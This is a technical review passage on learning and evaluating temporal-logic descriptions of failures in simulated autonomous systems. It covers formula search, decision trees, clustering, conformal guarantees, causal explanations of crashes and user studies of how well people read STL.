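In the third situation, the formula is a weak explanation because only 16.4% of matching runs failed, though this is still about 90 times the failure rate of importance sampling. The formula allows four sequences for the first two time steps, all equally common in the samples: signal then signal, signal then slowdown, slowdown then signal, and two slowdowns. Toggling the signal twice presumably switches it on and off again, so this sequence may well be harmless. If only one of the four caused failures, it would do so about two thirds of the time, and a formula for that sequence alone would be far more precise.

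Under the assumed model, one run in a thousand satisfies the turn-signal formula, but only one in a million satisfies the speed-up formula. The likelihoods that Corso and Kochenderfer report don't show this difference. They report the average probability of the disturbances in a run, which is 0.82 for the turn-signal formula and 0.78 for the speed-up formula. These averages are close because nearly every step in both is normal. An engineer deciding which fault to repair first needs the probability that a run satisfies the formula, which is easy to calculate here.

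### A crosswalk and an exact acceleration

The second scenario has continuous disturbances. A car starts 35 metres from a crosswalk at 11.7 metres per second, and a pedestrian starts 4 metres from the centre of the lane, walking at 1.5 metres per second. The search controls four kinds of sensor error and the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions. Corso and Kochenderfer tested one setting with small sensor errors and one with larger ones.

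With small errors, the best formula was □(aₓ = 0.019 ∧ a_y = −0.026), where aₓ is the acceleration along the road and a_y the acceleration across it, in metres per second squared. With larger errors, it was □(aₓ = −0.32 ∧ a_y = −0.27 ∧ n = 0.26), where n is the error in the pedestrian's measured speed across the road. Both formulas led to failure in every sample, while importance sampling led to failure in 13% of samples with small errors and 8% with larger ones.

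These formulas have a failure rate of 100%, but their coverage is zero. They require accelerations to equal exact values, such as 0.019, at every time step, and in a continuous model the probability of such a match is zero. In effect, each formula describes a single failure. The reported likelihoods also suggest this, because they are identical across the sampled failures apart from rounding error. If the unrestricted sensor errors had varied between samples and counted towards the likelihood, the likelihood would have varied too.

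The numbers can still be useful if read as approximate values. An acceleration of −0.026 changes the pedestrian's speed by less than 0.1 metres per second in three seconds, so the formula for small errors essentially describes someone crossing at a steady pace. The collision comes after 3.0 seconds, about as long as the car would need to reach the crosswalk without braking. If the car fails to stop for a pedestrian who behaves this normally, the fault is much more serious than such a specific formula suggests. An engineer could check this by replacing each exact value with a range, such as −0.2 to 0.2, and measuring the failure rate again.

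In the setting with larger errors, the pedestrian slows down and drifts towards the car, while the car measures their crossing speed as 0.26 metres per second too high. The car may therefore expect the pedestrian to clear the lane sooner than they do. Here, too, a range of values would show whether the failure depends on the general pattern or only on these exact numbers.

### Why the score favours narrow formulas

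The exact values result from the objective, which averages the density of the failures that match a formula. An average can't exceed the largest value being averaged, so the best possible formula matches only the most probable failure, which is also what adaptive stress testing looks for.

The two-region example, in which the system fails if x₁ exceeds 3 or x₂ falls below −3.2, shows how strong this effect is:

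| Formula | Score | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 0 | 0.00177 | 100% | 0% |
| x₁ above 3 | 0.00065 | 100% | 66% |
| x₂ below −3.2 | 0.00035 | 100% | 34% |
| x₁ above 2.5 | 0.00014 | 22% | 66% |

(The table counts the boundary point x₁ = 3 as a failure.) The objective rightly penalises low precision, but it scores a description of one point nearly three times as high as a complete description of the larger region. This did little harm in the left-turn tests, because a step without restrictions is normal 97.6% of the time. But with continuous disturbances, every additional exact value can raise the score. A search that rewarded both precision and coverage would avoid the problem, though measuring coverage requires a representative sample of failures.

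The method also returns only one formula per search. In the two-region example, even a search limited to broad formulas would return "x₁ above 3" and leave the x₂ region unreported. Corso and Kochenderfer got different formulas only by changing the starting situation or the assumed size of the sensor errors, and two of their three left turns revealed the same mistake about turn signals. They leave good coverage of the disturbance space to future work. One option is to repeat the search but score trajectories that match an earlier formula as zero, much as a rule learner adds rules for the failures it hasn't yet described.

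### Trees of timed questions

An engineer who already has passing and failing runs can treat this as a classification problem and look for a formula that one group satisfies and the other violates. The recorded signals of a run are called a *trace*. In *A Decision Tree Approach to Data Classification using Signal Temporal Logic* (2016), Bombara, Vasile and colleagues build a decision tree in which each test has its own time interval. The simplest tests have the form ◇[t₁,t₂](x > c) or □[t₁,t₂](x > c), or the same with ≤. For each signal and each form of test, an optimiser searches for the two times and the threshold that best separate the traces.

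Ordinary impurity measures make this difficult. If a threshold moves from 10 to 10.1 and no trace changes sides, the impurity stays the same, so the optimiser has no direction to follow. Bombara and colleagues therefore weight each trace by its robustness, which is its distance from the border between satisfying and violating the formula. Small changes in the threshold then change the score, and the chosen border tends to lie further from the traces on both sides.

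They tested the method on a simulated fuel controller for a petrol engine, with 600 normal runs and 600 in which one or both of two sensors developed a fault at a random time. With simple questions, the tree misclassified 3.5% of runs and took 18 minutes to train. With nested questions, such as whether a signal stays low for half a second at some point, it misclassified 5.4% and took about 15 hours. The two versions also differed in their optimiser, impurity measure and maximum depth, so nesting may not explain the differences in the results.

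One of the formulas with nested questions is short enough to read. It describes normal runs, so a run counts as faulty if it breaks any of its three parts:

- The oxygen reading stays at or below 0.13 for about 0.6 seconds.
- The oxygen reading stays above 0.99 for 0.03 seconds.
- The pressure reading stays above 0.90 for about 0.4 seconds.

This is more useful than a single yes-or-no answer, because the parts distinguish between faults in the two sensors.

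### The shortest formula first

Tree formulas can become long. Bombara and colleagues also classified simulated ships approaching a harbour, some of which made a suspicious detour to an island or turned back to sea. Their method misclassified only 0.7% of the ships, but the formula had five timed conditions joined by several layers of "and", "or" and "not".

*Interpretable Classification of Time-Series Data using Efficient Enumerative Techniques* (Mohammadinejad et al., 2020) tries *parametric* formulas in order of length. These have blanks in place of numbers, such as □[0,τ](x < c). For each formula, the algorithm looks for values for the blanks (here τ and c) that separate the two groups, and it stops at the first formula that is accurate enough.

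For normal ships, it found

(y ≥ 19.7) U[0,49.2] (x ≤ 24.9)

The short formula means that the ship stays away from the island until it gets near the harbour, which it does within about 49 time units. The trees needed a longer formula partly because their questions could use only "always" and "eventually". The short formula misclassified 5% of the test traces, compared with 0.7% for the tree. However, it was trained on only 100 traces, while each tree was trained on 1,800, so formula length alone doesn't explain the gap.

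Many formulas express the same condition in different ways. For example, "always below 5" means the same as "not eventually 5 or more". To avoid testing both, the algorithm calculates the robustness of each new formula for a few random traces and parameter values, and skips the formula if the values match those of an earlier one. This cut the time for the ship formula from 65 minutes to 45. The check can also discard a formula that differs from an earlier one only on traces outside the random selection.

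The stopping rule can accept a useless formula when failures are rare. The algorithm accepts any formula that misclassifies fewer than 10% of the traces. If only 5% of the traces came from failed runs, a formula that matched no traces would misclassify only 5% of them and would be accepted. The test data contained many failed and many successful runs, so the problem didn't arise there. With realistic failure rates, an engineer would have to limit the errors on failed and successful runs separately.

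One test comes close to describing a failure in terms of its disturbances. Mohammadinejad and colleagues fed 31 alternating input signals to a controller and labelled each by whether the output settled. For the signals that kept the output oscillating, the algorithm found □[0,368] ◇[0,21](x ≥ 1), which means that the input never goes more than 21 seconds without reaching 1. In these tests, that corresponds to signals with a period below 42 seconds. This makes physical sense, because such signals change again before the system has time to settle. The formula separated the two groups without error, although 31 signals is a small test.

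In a test with a train whose brakes fail, the method found only that the speed of normal trains always stays below 35.9 metres per second. This formula separates normal runs from failures with 2% errors, but an engineer already knows that a train without brakes goes too fast. A learned formula can describe the cause of a failure only if the traces include signals that record it.

### Checking a formula against new failures

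A formula can fit the recorded runs and still be wrong about others. In *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models* (2020), Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic add a check to the enumeration. They look for a formula that describes safe inputs, so that the system meets its requirement whenever the input satisfies the formula:

1. Draw random inputs, simulate them, and label each as good or bad.
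2. Try parametric formulas in order of length until one separates the two groups accurately.
3. Search for a counterexample, meaning an input that satisfies the formula but makes the system fail.
4. If the search finds one, add it to the bad inputs and return to step 2. Otherwise, return the formula.

For a component that only delays its input by one second, the requirement "the output is positive from second 1 to second 100" should lead to the formula "the input is positive from second 0 to second 99".

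The negation of a safe-input formula describes all other inputs, including the failures. It probably covers most failures, because any failure it misses is a counterexample to the safe-input formula, and the method searches for those. But the search doesn't look for safe inputs that the formula excludes. A very cautious formula could therefore classify many harmless inputs as dangerous, and its negation would have high coverage but low precision. Corso and Kochenderfer's crosswalk formulas have the opposite weakness of low coverage.

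### Templates and logical clustering

An engineer who knows what kind of pattern to look for can write the parametric formula by hand and let an algorithm fill in the numbers. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) takes this approach with insulin controllers. A hazard analysis provides the form of each safety rule, and data from simulated or real systems provide the thresholds. Learning only the thresholds takes less data than learning the whole formula, but it can't reveal a kind of pattern that the engineer didn't anticipate.

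Templates can also separate a collection into groups without any labels. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, turn the blanks of a template into behaviour descriptors. One of their templates, for a car that changes lanes, is

◇(lane change ∧ ◇(0,τ] (x − x_ref > a))

The formula holds if, within τ seconds of a lane change, the car's position x exceeds its target x_ref by more than a. For each trace, the algorithm finds the largest overshoot a for which the formula holds, and then the shortest time τ in which the car reaches it. It finds both quickly by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. If the formula holds for an overshoot of 0.5 metres, it also holds for every smaller value, so one check rules out half of the remaining range. Ten checks narrow a range of one metre to about a millimetre.

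Every trace then becomes a point with two coordinates, and an ordinary clustering algorithm groups the points. In an example with seven traces, the algorithm found three groups: cars that followed the target closely, cars that overshot it by a lot, and cars that didn't follow it at all. Dynamic time warping put a car with a large overshoot in the same group as one with a small overshoot, because their paths looked alike before the lane change. The template ignores everything before the lane change.

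The method can also translate a group back into a formula. It draws a box around the group's points and describes the box by its corners. Suppose one group has overshoots between 0.2 and 0.5 metres, reached after 1 to 3 seconds. Write φ(a, τ) for the template with its blanks filled in. The formula for the group is

φ(0.2, 3) ∧ ¬φ(0.5, 3) ∧ ¬φ(0.2, 1)

In words, the car overshoots by more than 0.2 metres within three seconds, but not by more than 0.5 metres, and not by more than 0.2 metres within the first second. The length of such a formula grows only in proportion to the number of blanks in its template, so a readable template gives a readable formula.

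Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues applied this to a prototype controller for a diesel engine. They cut 33 recordings into more than two million one-second traces and used an overshoot template to sort these into five groups. Two of the groups contained real overshoots, one soon after a change in the target and the other noticeably later. The late group might come from a slow response or from oscillations that grow before they die away, so the two groups could well need different repairs.

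The groups depend heavily on the template. With a template for lane changes on a Californian highway, one group of 115 traces mixed two very different manoeuvres. In one, a car changed lanes, stayed there for about a minute and changed again. In the other, a car briefly moved out to pass a slower one. The researchers noticed this only when they looked at examples, and then divided the group further. The groups also depend on which blank is filled in first. *Time Series Learning using Monotonic Logical Properties* (2018), a follow-up paper, avoids this choice by comparing the full set of parameter values that each trace satisfies.

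An engineer could look for failure modes by applying the template to failed runs only. Each group would then have its own formula, which none of the other methods here provides directly. But like other clustering methods, this one ignores safe runs, so the engineer would need to test the formulas' precision separately.

### What each method needs and returns

| Method | What it needs | What it returns |
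|---|---|---|
| Formula search (Corso and Kochenderfer) | A simulator, a disturbance model and a grammar | One formula for disturbances that cause failure |
| STL decision tree (Bombara and colleagues) | Labelled runs and a list of simple timed questions | An accurate but often long formula |
| Enumeration (Mohammadinejad and colleagues) | Labelled runs and a grammar | The first short formula with few enough errors |
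| Filling in a template | A template and recorded runs | The missing times and thresholds |
| Logical clustering (Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues) | A template and unlabelled runs | Several groups, each with a formula |

A formula search can show that certain disturbances are enough to cause a failure from a given starting situation. It forces the disturbances to satisfy the formula, leaves everything else to chance, and checks whether nearly every run fails. A formula learned from recorded runs may only describe something that tends to accompany failure, such as a train's excessive speed.

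Methods that learn from labelled runs can use failures from any source, including an archive, a sampler or real-world driving, but the formulas will reflect any mode collapse in the original search. An engineer could also combine the two approaches by learning formulas about the disturbances from a varied collection of failures, then using Corso and Kochenderfer's sampling to test whether new trajectories that satisfy each formula fail.

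### Neural networks that learn formulas

In *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) survey methods for learning temporal logic formulas. They find that most work on STL either restricts the formula's structure or only fits its time intervals, and that only a few methods can learn formulas of any structure.

Some newer methods learn a formula's structure and its numbers together, as one would train a neural network. *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes one such method, TLINet. Its layers correspond to the parts of a formula: comparisons, temporal operators, and "and" or "or". Training works by small adjustments, but there is nothing halfway between "always" and "eventually", so TLINet gives the choice a probability p and adds a penalty proportional to p(1 − p). The penalty is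 largest when p is 0.5 and disappears when p is 0 or 1, which pushes the network towards a definite choice. Another penalty removes parts that contribute little. After training, an engineer can read a normal STL formula from the network.

*Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes* (2026) describes other methods, which learn one formula per class and compare how strongly a trace satisfies each. Each failure mode could be treated as a class, but someone would first have to assign the failures to modes. These two papers study communication networks and general time-series classification. They show that neural networks can learn readable formulas, but they are only indirect evidence about failures of learned controllers.

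*Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) tests its descriptions on failures, but it uses decision trees instead of temporal formulas. Its method learns from simulations which inputs bring the system close to violating its STL requirement, then searches for failures among the inputs that fit the tree's explanation. It found a violation in 33 of 37 benchmark problems, which is good evidence that descriptions can guide a search. However, a description can lead to a failure without matching most failures or explaining any of them.

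### Language models that write formulas

Language models can write logical rules quickly, so researchers have begun to combine them with automatic checks. *Grammar-Constrained Refinement of Safety Operational Rules Using Language in the Loop* (Gaaloul, Ghazal and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to correct rules that predict when a driving controller will pass or fail. When a rule predicts a simulation's outcome incorrectly, the method looks for the smallest change to the input that makes the outcome match the prediction. The language model receives the original and changed inputs and proposes a new version of the rule. The method checks this version against the grammar, the other rules and the recorded runs, and asks the model for another if any check fails.

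The data came from 198 random simulations of a lane-keeping system. The method removed the inconsistencies from a rule that a conventional algorithm had learned, although the quality of the corrections depended on the language model. The grammar has no temporal operators, so the rules can't describe the order or timing of events.

An example that Gaaloul and colleagues use to explain the method shows how a rule can pass such checks and still be misleading. The original rule predicts a pass if the car ahead is less than 5 metres away and the tested car is moving. A run with a gap of 4.2 metres fails, while one with 4.0 metres passes, so the language model changes the limit to 4.1 metres. The new rule fits both runs, but it predicts that a moving car is safe when it is very close to the car ahead and makes no prediction for larger gaps, which is the opposite of what an engineer would expect.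 Gaaloul and colleagues warn that language models can produce changes that fit the observed outcomes without a good reason, and they call for stronger checks of meaning.

Language models can also work in the other direction, from a formula to a failure. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), a model reads an STL requirement and proposes inputs that make the system violate it. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from an ordinary-language description of an event, such as a car cutting in at a short distance. A language model turns the description into an STL formula, and a program checks the formula and returns any errors for correction. An optimiser then changes a realistic traffic scene as little as possible to satisfy the formula.

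Each part of the formula specifies which vehicle's motion the optimiser may change to satisfy it. Without this rule, the optimiser can satisfy the requirement that the tested car stays safe by moving the attacker out of the way, which cancels the attack. The optimiser therefore plans the attack first, against a car that doesn't react, and then plans the tested car's response. A successful response shows that the car could have avoided the collision, so a planner that crashes in the same scene has made a mistake.

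Zeng and colleagues obtained at least one valid scene for 11 of the 16 types of pre-crash situation that their public driving data could express. Learned planners failed more often in the generated scenes than in the original ones, which is evidence that a formula written from a person's description can help find failures in learned controllers. But the person has to name the type of situation first, so the method only tests known kinds of danger. For example, it can't reveal that a planner relies too heavily on turn signals unless someone thinks to describe a car with a misleading signal.

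## How far can a failure description be trusted?

In Corso and Kochenderfer's own test, 497 of 500 runs that matched their turn-signal formula ended in a collision. The test measures only how often matching runs fail. An engineer also needs to know how much of the total failure probability the formula accounts for, whether it names the cause, and whether other people will understand it correctly.

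A description can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. The crosswalk formulas, for example, had perfect precision but no coverage, and the pole-balancing rules predicted failures well but were hard to read.

### What 500 failures out of 500 show

Suppose an engineer simulates 500 trajectories that match a description, and all of them fail. The true precision could still be slightly below 100%, because the sample may have missed a few safe runs by chance. If the precision is q, the probability of 500 failures in a row is q⁵⁰⁰. This probability falls to 5% when

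q = 0.05^(1/500) ≈ 0.994

A description with a precision below 99.4% would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the engineer can put the precision at 99.4% or more with 95% confidence. Other results give other bounds:

| Matching runs that failed | Precision is at least |
|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% |
| 500 of 500 | 99.4% |
| 497 of 500 (turn-signal formula) | 98.5% |
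| 82 of 500 (formula for the third left turn) | 14% |

These bounds assume that the engineer chose the description before drawing the samples. A search that tries many formulas will pick some that score well by chance. If it tests 1,000 formulas on 20 trajectories each, and every formula has a true precision of 80%, about 12 will get a perfect score by chance. The bound for 20 out of 20 would wrongly put their precision at 86% or more. Corso and Kochenderfer avoided this problem by drawing 500 new trajectories after the search ended.

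The bounds also apply only to trajectories drawn the same way as those tested. After 500 failures out of 500, up to 0.6% of matching runs could still be safe. If those safe runs were ten times as common in real traffic, relative to the failing ones, their share could rise to 5.7%. A sampler may never produce certain trajectories, in which case the test provides no evidence about them. For the turn-signal formula, the other car always started 29 metres away at 20 metres per second, so the bound of 98.5% doesn't extend to a car that starts 50 metres away.

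### Why precision says nothing about coverage

All 500 samples match the description, so they contain no information about failures that don't match it. But precision does help to calculate coverage if the engineer also knows two other probabilities:

coverage = precision × P(match) / P(failure)

For example, the turn-signal formula matches one run in 1,000 under the assumed traffic model. It would therefore cover about half of all failures if one run in 500 failed, but only 5% if one run in 50 failed.

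The total failure probability is the hard part to estimate, because a sampler that misses a failure mode will underestimate the total and therefore overestimate coverage.

An engineer can estimate a description's coverage, the share of failures that match it, by counting the matches in a representative sample of failures. If 66 of 100 independent failures match, the 95% confidence interval for coverage is about 56% to 75%. A failure mode missing from the sample would distort this estimate.

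### Guarantees for learned formulas

Algorithms that learn formulas from recorded runs usually provide no such bounds. *Learning Temporal Logic Predicates from Data with Statistical Guarantees* (Soroka, Sinha and Lall, 2024) adds one using *conformal prediction*, which measures a predictor's errors on new data and widens its later predictions accordingly.

Suppose a predictor sees the start of a trajectory and estimates a formula's robustness over the whole trajectory at between 0.30 and 0.60. A positive value means that the trajectory satisfies the formula. The engineer tries the predictor on nine other trajectories, and the true value is never more than 0.05 outside the predicted range. A tenth trajectory from the same source has a one in ten chance of producing the largest error of the ten. If the engineer widens each range by 0.05 at both ends, the widened range will contain the true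 value at least 90% of the time. In this example, that range is 0.25 to 0.65, which is entirely positive, so the method predicts that the trajectory will satisfy the formula.

In general, the guarantee for a new trajectory x is

P(lower(x) ≤ robustness(x) ≤ upper(x)) ≥ 1 − α

where the engineer chooses the permitted error rate α. It holds for any predictor and any formula, but it requires *exchangeable* trajectories, meaning that shuffling their order wouldn't change their joint probability. Independent runs of one controller in one simulator meet this condition. Runs of a repaired controller or runs in different traffic generally don't.

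The engineer supplies simple statements, such as "the path eventually enters region 3". The method trains and calibrates a robustness predictor for each statement, uses genetic programming to combine the statements with "and", "or" and "not", and then recalibrates the predictor for the finished formula. Soroka and colleagues tested this on 1,600 simulated paths, each of which passed through region 3, 4 or 5 and avoided regions 1 and 2. With α set to 10%, the true robustness fell outside the predicted range 15.0% of the time before recalibration and 10.1% afterwards, averaged over 50 trials.

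A formula can satisfy the guarantee and still be useless. "The path enters region 1 or doesn't enter region 1" is true of every path. When Soroka and colleagues removed a penalty for such formulas, 68% of the results were always true or always false. With the penalty, none were, but the formulas could still leave out a lot. One of the three they print is

(¬φ₁ ∨ φ₃ ∨ φ₄ ∨ φ₅) ∧ (¬φ₄ ∨ ¬φ₂)

where φ₁ means that the path enters region 1, and so on. Any path that avoids regions 1 and 2 satisfies this formula, even if it never enters region 3, 4 or 5. The same is true of the other two. All three formulas are correct, but they miss half of the pattern in the data.

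Soroka and colleagues didn't test the method on failures. If an engineer trained it only on failed runs, the guarantee would be about whether the next failure matches the formula, which is closer to coverage than to precision. It wouldn't limit how many safe runs also match. If the failures came from a collapsed search, the guarantee would apply only to further failures from that search. The error rate is also an average, so with α at 10%, the predictions could be wrong for every member of a failure mode that makes up 5% of the data.

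### What caused this crash?

Statistics can show that a description predicts failures, but finding a cause requires changing something and running the system again. Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, using a theory of *actual causality*, which concerns the causes of one particular event. They look for the obstacles that caused a particular crash, for example, rather than testing whether narrow roads cause crashes in general.

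The theory deals with cases where the simplest test of a cause fails. That test is whether the event would have happened without it. In a standard example, two arsonists each drop a lit match in a forest, and either match alone would burn it down. The fire would still have happened if either one of the matches had not been dropped, so by this test neither match caused it.

Elimelech and colleagues study a simulated car that a neural network steers along a track with obstacles. They remove some of the obstacles, run the simulation again and check whether the same crash happens. They had to adapt the theory in two ways, because it had previously dealt with systems such as image classifiers, which take in the whole input at once:

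- An explanation may include only obstacles that the car observed before the crash, since an obstacle further down the track can't have influenced it.
- A crash counts as the same only if the car hits the same obstacle. Without this condition, a set of obstacles that leads to an entirely different crash could count as an explanation.

A *sufficient explanation* is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when all the others are removed. A set is minimal if no smaller part of it has the same effect. *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) adds the *necessary explanation*, a minimal set of obstacles whose removal from the original scene prevents the crash. In the forest fire example, each match alone is a sufficient explanation, and the two matches together are the necessary one.

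### Reproducing a crash and preventing it

The main example by Yaacov and colleagues is a crash into obstacle 6:

| Obstacles on the track | Does the same crash happen? |
|---|---|
| All of them | Yes |
| Only 3, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| Only 1, 5 and 6 | Yes |
| All except 3 | Yes |
| All except 1 and 3 | No |
| Only 1 and 3 | No |

Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 are a sufficient explanation. An engineer who wants more examples of this crash can keep those three and vary the rest of the scene. But the explanation is a poor guide to preventing the crash. Someone might conclude that removing obstacle 3 would help, yet the car still crashes, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also enough. Removing 1 and 3 together breaks both combinations, so these two obstacles are a necessary explanation, although they can't cause the crash by themselves. (Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but only because the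 car can't hit an obstacle that isn't there.)

Both definitions are narrower than they may sound. A sufficient explanation is tested only on a track with no other obstacles. Putting another obstacle back could make the car take a different path and miss obstacle 6, so the engineer has to rerun each new scene. Removing a necessary explanation only has to prevent the original crash, so the removal still counts as a success if the car hits obstacle 9 instead.

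The same distinction applies to formulas. Corso and Kochenderfer showed that the turn signal is enough to cause a collision against many different backgrounds, which is stronger evidence than one test on an empty track. To find out whether the signal is also necessary, an engineer could repeat the failed runs with only the signal changed back to normal and count how many still end in a collision.

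### The cost of finding an explanation

With n obstacles there are 2ⁿ sets to check, or 32,768 for 15 obstacles. Elimelech and colleagues therefore rank the obstacles by *responsibility*, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary explanation that contains the obstacle. An obstacle has a responsibility of 1 if removing it alone prevents the crash, and ½ if one other obstacle must be removed with it.

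The method estimates each obstacle's responsibility for a crash by removing obstacles at random. It then adds obstacles to an empty track, starting with those it ranked most responsible, until the crash happens again. Finally, it looks for a smaller set of the added obstacles that still causes the crash. Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives medians, and its last three columns show the number of simulations.

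| Obstacles | Size of explanation | Exhaustive search | Ranking from 100 samples | Ranking from 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 137 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 177 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 |

The explanations are short, which helps readers. Elimelech and colleagues' conclusion that the ranking saves simulations is only partly true. With 200 samples, it saves simulations for scenes with 12 or more obstacles but uses more than an exhaustive search for smaller scenes. With 100 samples, it was slightly worse than an exhaustive search for the largest scenes.

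Yaacov and colleagues used a similar ranking to find necessary explanations for 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, LiteRacer and MetaDrive, with 15 to 19 obstacles per scene. They didn't allow the search to remove the obstacle that the car had hit. For every type of track and number of obstacles, the ranking needed fewer simulations than an exhaustive search, but the savings ranged from 5% to 78%.

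They also tested whether necessary explanations help to find a *counterfactual*, a similar scene in which the original crash doesn't happen. Their method used a third of its 400 simulations to find necessary explanations, then moved only the obstacles in those explanations. They compared it with random changes to the scene and with DeCaF, which uses earlier passes and failures to learn where a safe scene is likely to be.

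In LiteRacer, necessary explanations and random changes always led to a scene without the original crash, while DeCaF sometimes failed. In MetaDrive, no method always succeeded, but necessary explanations had the highest success rate. They had a clearer advantage in how little they changed the scene. On one narrow, winding track with 19 obstacles, their average distance from the original scene was 0.42, compared with 0.67 for DeCaF and 1.03 for random changes. DeCaF found a closer scene than necessary explanations did in only one of the 75 settings.

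### Moving obstacles instead of removing them

Removing an obstacle is a crude change, because a crash may depend on the obstacle's exact position. In *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026) therefore move obstacles and measure the distance between the new scene and the original. They define an obstacle's responsibility as 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance for the smallest change that involves the obstacle and prevents the crash.

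In their example, removing any one of obstacles 0, 5, 7, 8 and 9 prevents the crash, so all five have a responsibility of 1 under the older definition. The new values separate them:

| Obstacle | 0 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.66 |

The three highest values belong to obstacles 7, 8 and 9, which form the only sufficient explanation of this crash. Obstacle 8's value of 0.90 corresponds to a change of 0.11, and obstacle 0's value of 0.36 to a change of 1.8, so the crash was much more sensitive to the position of obstacle 8.

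Yaacov and colleagues tested the rankings on another 1,500 crashes, with 10 to 14 obstacles each. For each crash, they found all the sufficient explanations and gave a ranking a higher score the earlier it included the obstacles in them. The average score over all settings was 0.17 for the older ranking and 0.34 for the new one. Finding an explanation also took fewer simulations with the new ranking.

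These three studies give the best evidence about causes, because they test each explanation by rerunning the system. But they treat the controller as a black box, so they can identify which obstacles mattered but not why the network steered as it did. They also explain one crash at a time, so to describe a whole failure mode, an engineer would have to explain many of its crashes and look for what the explanations have in common.

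### Can people understand the formulas?

Researchers often give readability as a reason to use temporal logic. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls STL an "intuitive formal framework", and Soroka and colleagues describe temporal logic rules as "human-interpretable". In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023), Siu, Leahy and Mann examined 25 papers that made such claims and found that none had tested the claims on people other than the papers' authors.

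Sixty-two people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods, then took a test. Each participant saw the starting position of a simple capture-the-flag game on a grid and an STL specification of how a robot would move. They had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game, some of those plans could lose, or no plan could satisfy the specification.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would give 33%. But half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

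People usually judged valid specifications correctly but usually misjudged those that allowed the robot to lose, which is a dangerous kind of error. They may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Participants who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but they were just as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve these results with a method from teaching in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*. Before answering, some participants had to draw paths that satisfied the specification, and some of them also received feedback on whether their paths were correct. Participants had only two possible answers this time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

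| Group | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No drawing | 62% |
| Drawing without feedback | 66% |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% |

The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, although drawing roughly doubled the time people spent. Without feedback, about a third of the paths they drew broke the specification. The averages exclude eight people who gave up.

These tests were harder than reading a typical failure description. The specifications in the 2023 study had 17 to 49 symbols, many more than the turn-signal formula, and participants had to consider every plan that a specification allowed. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues studied how people understand a related logic without numerical time limits. For some questions, participants only had to decide whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers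 and found that people did better on this task but still had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match.

Engineers need to be able to check whether a recorded crash fits a formula and to decide whether a change to the controller will prevent all the crashes the formula describes. The first task involves one run, but the second requires thinking about every run that could match.

### Do translations and examples help?

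Siu and colleagues also tested alternatives to raw formulas, showing some specifications as indented English text and others as decision trees. Participants preferred the text, but neither format led to significantly more correct answers, so the difficulty isn't just the symbols. However, the text was a literal translation, and a short summary written for the purpose might work better.

A language model could write such summaries, but they could be easier to read than the original description and still be wrong. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* warns that translations from English into STL need careful human supervision for this reason. Translating STL into English carries the same risk.

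*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) provides better evidence that a good display can help. It presents ASQ-IT, a tool for finding video clips of an agent's behaviour. Users choose a start, an end and a constraint from menus, and the tool turns these choices into a temporal logic formula and shows clips that satisfy it. For example, a user can search for clips in which a car starts in lane 1 behind another car and ends in lane 4.

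Forty people without training in logic took the first test, and the analysis included 38 of them. After about ten minutes of instruction, they matched queries to clips and written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% chose the right answer from four options. Most errors came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the constraint on what happens between the start and the end.

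This result suggests that people can quickly learn to use simple temporal descriptions if they can see what the descriptions mean. It doesn't contradict the earlier results, because participants matched one query to one clip or sentence and used a small set of fixed patterns.

Hurley and colleagues suggest showing people edge cases automatically. A program could use robustness values to find varied trajectories that barely satisfy a formula. For the turn-signal formula, an engineer could see a typical collision, one of the three matching runs that ended safely, and a run with the same traffic but a normal signal. Seeing the exceptions might counter people's tendency to accept a formula's apparent meaning, but none of these studies tested such a display.

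### The simulator sets a limit

A description can pass all four tests and still be wrong about the real world, because the tests only compare it with the simulator. For example, the ACAS X categories depend on simulated pilots who take five seconds to respond to a first advisory. If real pilots responded in three seconds, some of the near-collisions might not happen, though the rules would still describe the simulated encounters correctly. The causal studies have a similar limit, since all their crashes involve a simulated car on a track with stationary obstacles.

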